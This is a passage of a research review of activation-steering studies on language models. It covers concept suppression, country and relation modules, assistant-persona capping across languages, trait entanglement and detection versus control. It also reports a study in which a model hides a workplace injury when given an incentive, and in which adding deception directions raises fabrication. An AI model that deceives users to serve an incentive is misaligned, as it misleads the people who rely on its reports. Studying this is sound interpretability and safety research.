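| Neurons, partly suppressed | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Neurons, set to zero | 0.10 | 16.91 |
| SAE features, partly suppressed | 0.60 | 0.23 |
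| SAE features, set to zero | 0.60 | 4.76 |

Setting features to zero was as selective as partly suppressing them, but raised perplexity twenty times as much. For word classes, partial suppression had a selectivity of only 0.30, and setting features to zero had a selectivity of 0, so it harmed the target class no more than the others. Emotions scored even lower than word classes with partial suppression, at 0.23, so the low scores for word classes may not mean that grammar is harder to edit than meaning.

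Fereidouni and colleagues tested the effect on unrelated meaning only with other concepts from the same dataset. An edit that suppresses sport while sparing business news might still damage arithmetic. They also measured perplexity, but their main results include no paraphrases, other languages or random edits. They compared their method with four others that target the same concept. This shows which method works best, but not how much effect any edit of that size would have.

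### Swapping countries and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, edited groups of features that span several layers of Gemma 2 2B. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across a prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then discarded features that activate on more than 1% of ordinary tokens and treated each remaining connected group as a module.

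Given a prompt about China's capital, the model normally answers "Beijing". Switching off the China module and amplifying the Nigeria module changed the answer to "Abuja". Replacing the capital module with the language module gave "Chinese", and making both swaps gave "English", Nigeria's official language. The table shows how often such swaps produced the intended answer.

| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
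|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The verb task included the only clearly grammatical relation, the past tense. Swapping in the past-tense module never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that a specialised past-tense module is of little use to the model because every verb has a past tense. But swapping in the modules for synonyms and antonyms never worked either, so the failures weren't limited to grammatical relations.

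These modules may look separate from grammar partly because of how the researchers found them. In preliminary experiments, removing the frequently active features that their method normally excludes made the output incoherent in both syntax and meaning. Much of the model's grammar may therefore be in those excluded features.

They found the modules using statements such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima" and tested them on direct questions, so the edits survive a change of wording. They did not vary the language of the question. The answers were a word or two long, too short to test grammar. To test the effects on unrelated meaning, they switched off modules and measured accuracy on tasks the model had previously performed perfectly. With the country modules switched off, accuracy was 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Switching off the verb modules was less specific and lowered accuracy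 on country facts to 73%. The successful edits also amplified other modules, which this test did not cover.

The main results don't include a random edit for comparison. The swaps are convincing without one, because a random edit would hardly ever produce "Abuja". A random edit would be more useful for judging the damage to other tasks, because it could show whether removing any equally large group of features does as much harm.

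### Directions for traits and personas

Values are less clearly defined than countries. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods to look for a direction that represents the helpful assistant as a whole. The researchers had three models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The axis is the average hidden state for a model's ordinary replies minus the average over the roles.

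Their main edit, activation capping, changes a hidden state only if its reading along the axis *v* falls below a threshold *τ*:

*h*′ = *h* − min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0) *v*

With a threshold of 5, a reading of 3 rises to 5 and a reading of 7 stays the same. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping several layers reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. These tests cover unrelated abilities well, but the researchers also used them to choose the layers and the threshold, so the result may be a little optimistic.

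When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end of the axis, the models began to write mystical, poetic prose. The axis was found by comparing personas, but moving along it also changes style, perhaps because personas such as ghosts and prophets write differently from consultants in the training text.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) recomputes the axis in Qwen3-32B from prompts translated into 30 other languages. If the axis depended only on meaning, it should be nearly the same in every language. The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise can't explain most of this variation, because two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Even 0.378 is far above what two random directions would give,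 so the languages share part of the representation.

The threshold for capping transferred worse than the direction. The model's average ordinary reply lay above the English threshold only in English. A cap set in English would therefore alter ordinary replies in all the other languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. The axes may differ because the model learned a different assistant character from each language's training text, rather than because values are tied to grammar. The prompts were also machine translations that no native speaker had checked.

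In separate steering tests in nine of the languages, Yoo and colleagues used a random direction as a control and had a language model rate how damaged each reply was. The rating counts malformed syntax, which brings it closer to a grammar check than most coherence scores, but it also counts repetition and confused logic. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also measured coherence against persona strength, and compared edits to whole layers with edits to a few attention heads.

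### How far traits overlap

Researchers disagree about how independent trait directions are. *PERSONA* (2026) found them almost perpendicular. Making a model more nervous also made it more careless, but this side effect was only 18% as large as the intended effect. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine similarity of 0.68, and the direction for neuroticism pointed partly away from those for all the other traits.

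Making the trait directions perpendicular removes their overlap but also shortens them. With a cosine of 0.68 between openness and extraversion, the part of the openness direction perpendicular to extraversion has a length of √(1 − 0.68²), or 0.73. Removing the overlap with three more traits leaves even less. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* did this for all the traits, steering became much less effective. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead trains each new vector on hidden states that already contain the earlier edits, which also reduced interference.

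Some of the overlap may come from the examples used to find the directions. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), sycophancy and warmth stayed mixed even after the researchers made their vectors perpendicular. Hardly any training examples scored as warm but not sycophantic, although the researchers had designed each one to show only one trait. They suspect some examples inherently show both. Texts that are kind but critical, such as a gentle rejection letter, might help separate the two.

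The side effects can be far from the intended change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to hallucinate less, show less bias or stop refusing, and measured the effect on other behaviours. Their measure of entanglement is

√((1/*n*) Σ (*y*′ − *y*)²)

where *y* and *y*′ are a score before and after the edit, and *n* is the number of datasets outside the target behaviour. Squaring prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. A rise of 3 points and a fall of 4 give 3.5, although their average is only −0.5.

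All five steering methods had substantial side effects. Edits meant to reduce hallucination moved political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. In the standard setup, Siu and colleagues had already rejected any edit that greatly changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions. An edit can therefore pass this check and still affect answers to questions that nobody tested.

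### Detecting a property without controlling it

Even if a probe can read a property perfectly, its direction may not be the right one to edit. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds perfectly, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time.

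They then subtracted the average hidden state for real things from the average for invented ones and steered the model with the difference. This direction also separated real things from invented ones perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often. It was almost perpendicular to a direction that promotes refusal words (cosine −0.06). A different detection direction, based on the output weights for words such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers to about 40%.

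Output format was much easier to control. Gemma always wrapped data in code-block markers. Adding one direction removed them every time, while none of 100 random directions did. The same direction could also detect the format, but a detection direction computed from hidden states was almost perpendicular to it, as with invented things. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction doesn't predict whether steering will work.

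They also rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% with no edit to 73% for obviously invented things, and from 13% to 60% for subtler ones, with one wrongful refusal among 55 real questions. They did not compare this edit with the original detection direction. In an earlier test with 20 invented things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees did about equally well, so the rotation may have contributed little.

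Personality traits may show a similar gap. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found linear directions for the Big Five traits worked well as probes but less well for steering.

### Spontaneous and instructed deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested methods for detecting and controlling deception in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the instructed setting, the prompt states a fact and tells the model to answer honestly, fabricate an answer, or omit the fact. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt only gives the model a reason to deceive. For example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure injured a worker, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

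Luikham computed deception directions from the difference between average hidden states on deceptive and honest examples, and applied them at every token in layers 19 to 32. A language model rated the replies for deception from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings after subtracting directions taken from the last token of the prompt.

| Setting and type | No edit | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Six random directions |
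|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Instructed fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| Instructed omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |

Adding the directions had the opposite effect. In the spontaneous setting, adding the instructed direction raised fabrication from 6.2 to 84.8, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. No random direction raised it above 7.3.

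Because spontaneous fabrication was rare, Luikham also separately analyzed the scenarios where it had occurred. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest on average, so disturbance alone could account for about a third of the apparent success. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just 29 scenarios, but the difference from the random edits is large.

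Deception was easier to detect in the reply, but steering worked better with a direction taken from the end of the prompt. Probes trained on spontaneous replies were 93% accurate on the tokens of the reply but only 53% accurate, close to chance, on the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the spontaneous omission direction taken from the end of the prompt lowered omission from 49.7 to 14.0. When the direction was taken from the reply instead, omission was 55.2 and the text became less coherent.

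Different training data also worked best for detecting deception and for suppressing it. Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than those trained on instructed deception. A probe that sorted instructed replies perfectly into fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Yet the direction learned from instructed deception suppressed spontaneous fabrications better than the one learned from spontaneous deception.

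Luikham suggests that instructed deception leaves a more explicit trace, which strengthens the edit's effect. A related possibility is that the direction represents the instruction itself. The prompts in the instructed setting differ only in whether they ask for honesty or deception, so adding the direction may act like inserting the words "answer deceptively", and subtracting it like asking for honesty. Such an edit could work well without changing whatever makes the model deceive spontaneously. Consistent with this, the instructed and spontaneous directions for fabrication had a cosine of 0.05 at the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.52 over the replies.

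Normalisation could also explain, more simply, how a direction can be effective when a probe performs near chance. Luikham normalised the directions before applying them, which discards the size of the original difference. An average difference too small to classify single prompts could still point in the right direction and have an effect once amplified.

In the spontaneous setting, coherence stayed at 99 or 100 for the edits in the table, but the model became clearly worse at predicting other text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.8 to between 7.3 and 8.5, compared with at most 5.2 for edits of the same length in random directions. Random edits strong enough to raise perplexity equally would be a stricter control. Luikham did not test whether the edited model kept its knowledge or opinions.

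### Are targeted edits feasible?

The table summarises which checks the studies ran. A dash means that the main results include no such test.

| Study | Wording or language | Grammatical text | Unrelated meaning | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fereidouni and colleagues | – | Perplexity | Other concepts in the same dataset | – |
| Deng and colleagues | New question format | – | Other tasks, for removal only | – |
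| Lu and colleagues | – | – | Four benchmarks | – |
| Yoo and colleagues | Nine languages | Rating that includes syntax | – | Yes |
| Galeone and colleagues | New types of question | – | Questions about real things | Yes |
| Luikham | Transfer between two settings | Coherence and perplexity | – | Yes |

One view is that separate subspaces make targeted edits feasible. The country modules are the best evidence, because the researchers could replace the country, the relation or both and predict the answer. Fereidouni and colleagues also found that partial suppression was more selective in layers whose neurons or features separated concepts more (*r* = 0.77). If this relationship is causal, better feature dictionaries should allow cleaner edits.

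The opposing view is that entanglement makes side effects likely. This view is better supported for values, where the concepts overlap. Editing a module for a country such as China can leave other facts unchanged because few of them depend on that country. But honesty, warmth and willingness to refuse affect nearly every conversation, so editing one of them could change many more things.

The side effects that Siu and colleagues measured are changes in behaviour. Perpendicular directions would not rule them out, because later layers can still combine those directions.

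These edits may also damage grammar, which the studies barely tested. Meaning might suffer as well, since Acevedo and colleagues found that removing a sentence's syntactic average can also make its paraphrases less similar. Some deception probes flag sarcasm and fiction, so subtracting their directions could make a model more literal without making it more honest. A fair test would give the edited model a scenario that invites deception, a request for a short story and a set of minimal pairs, each in several languages. It would then compare the results with those of random edits that raise perplexity by the same amount.
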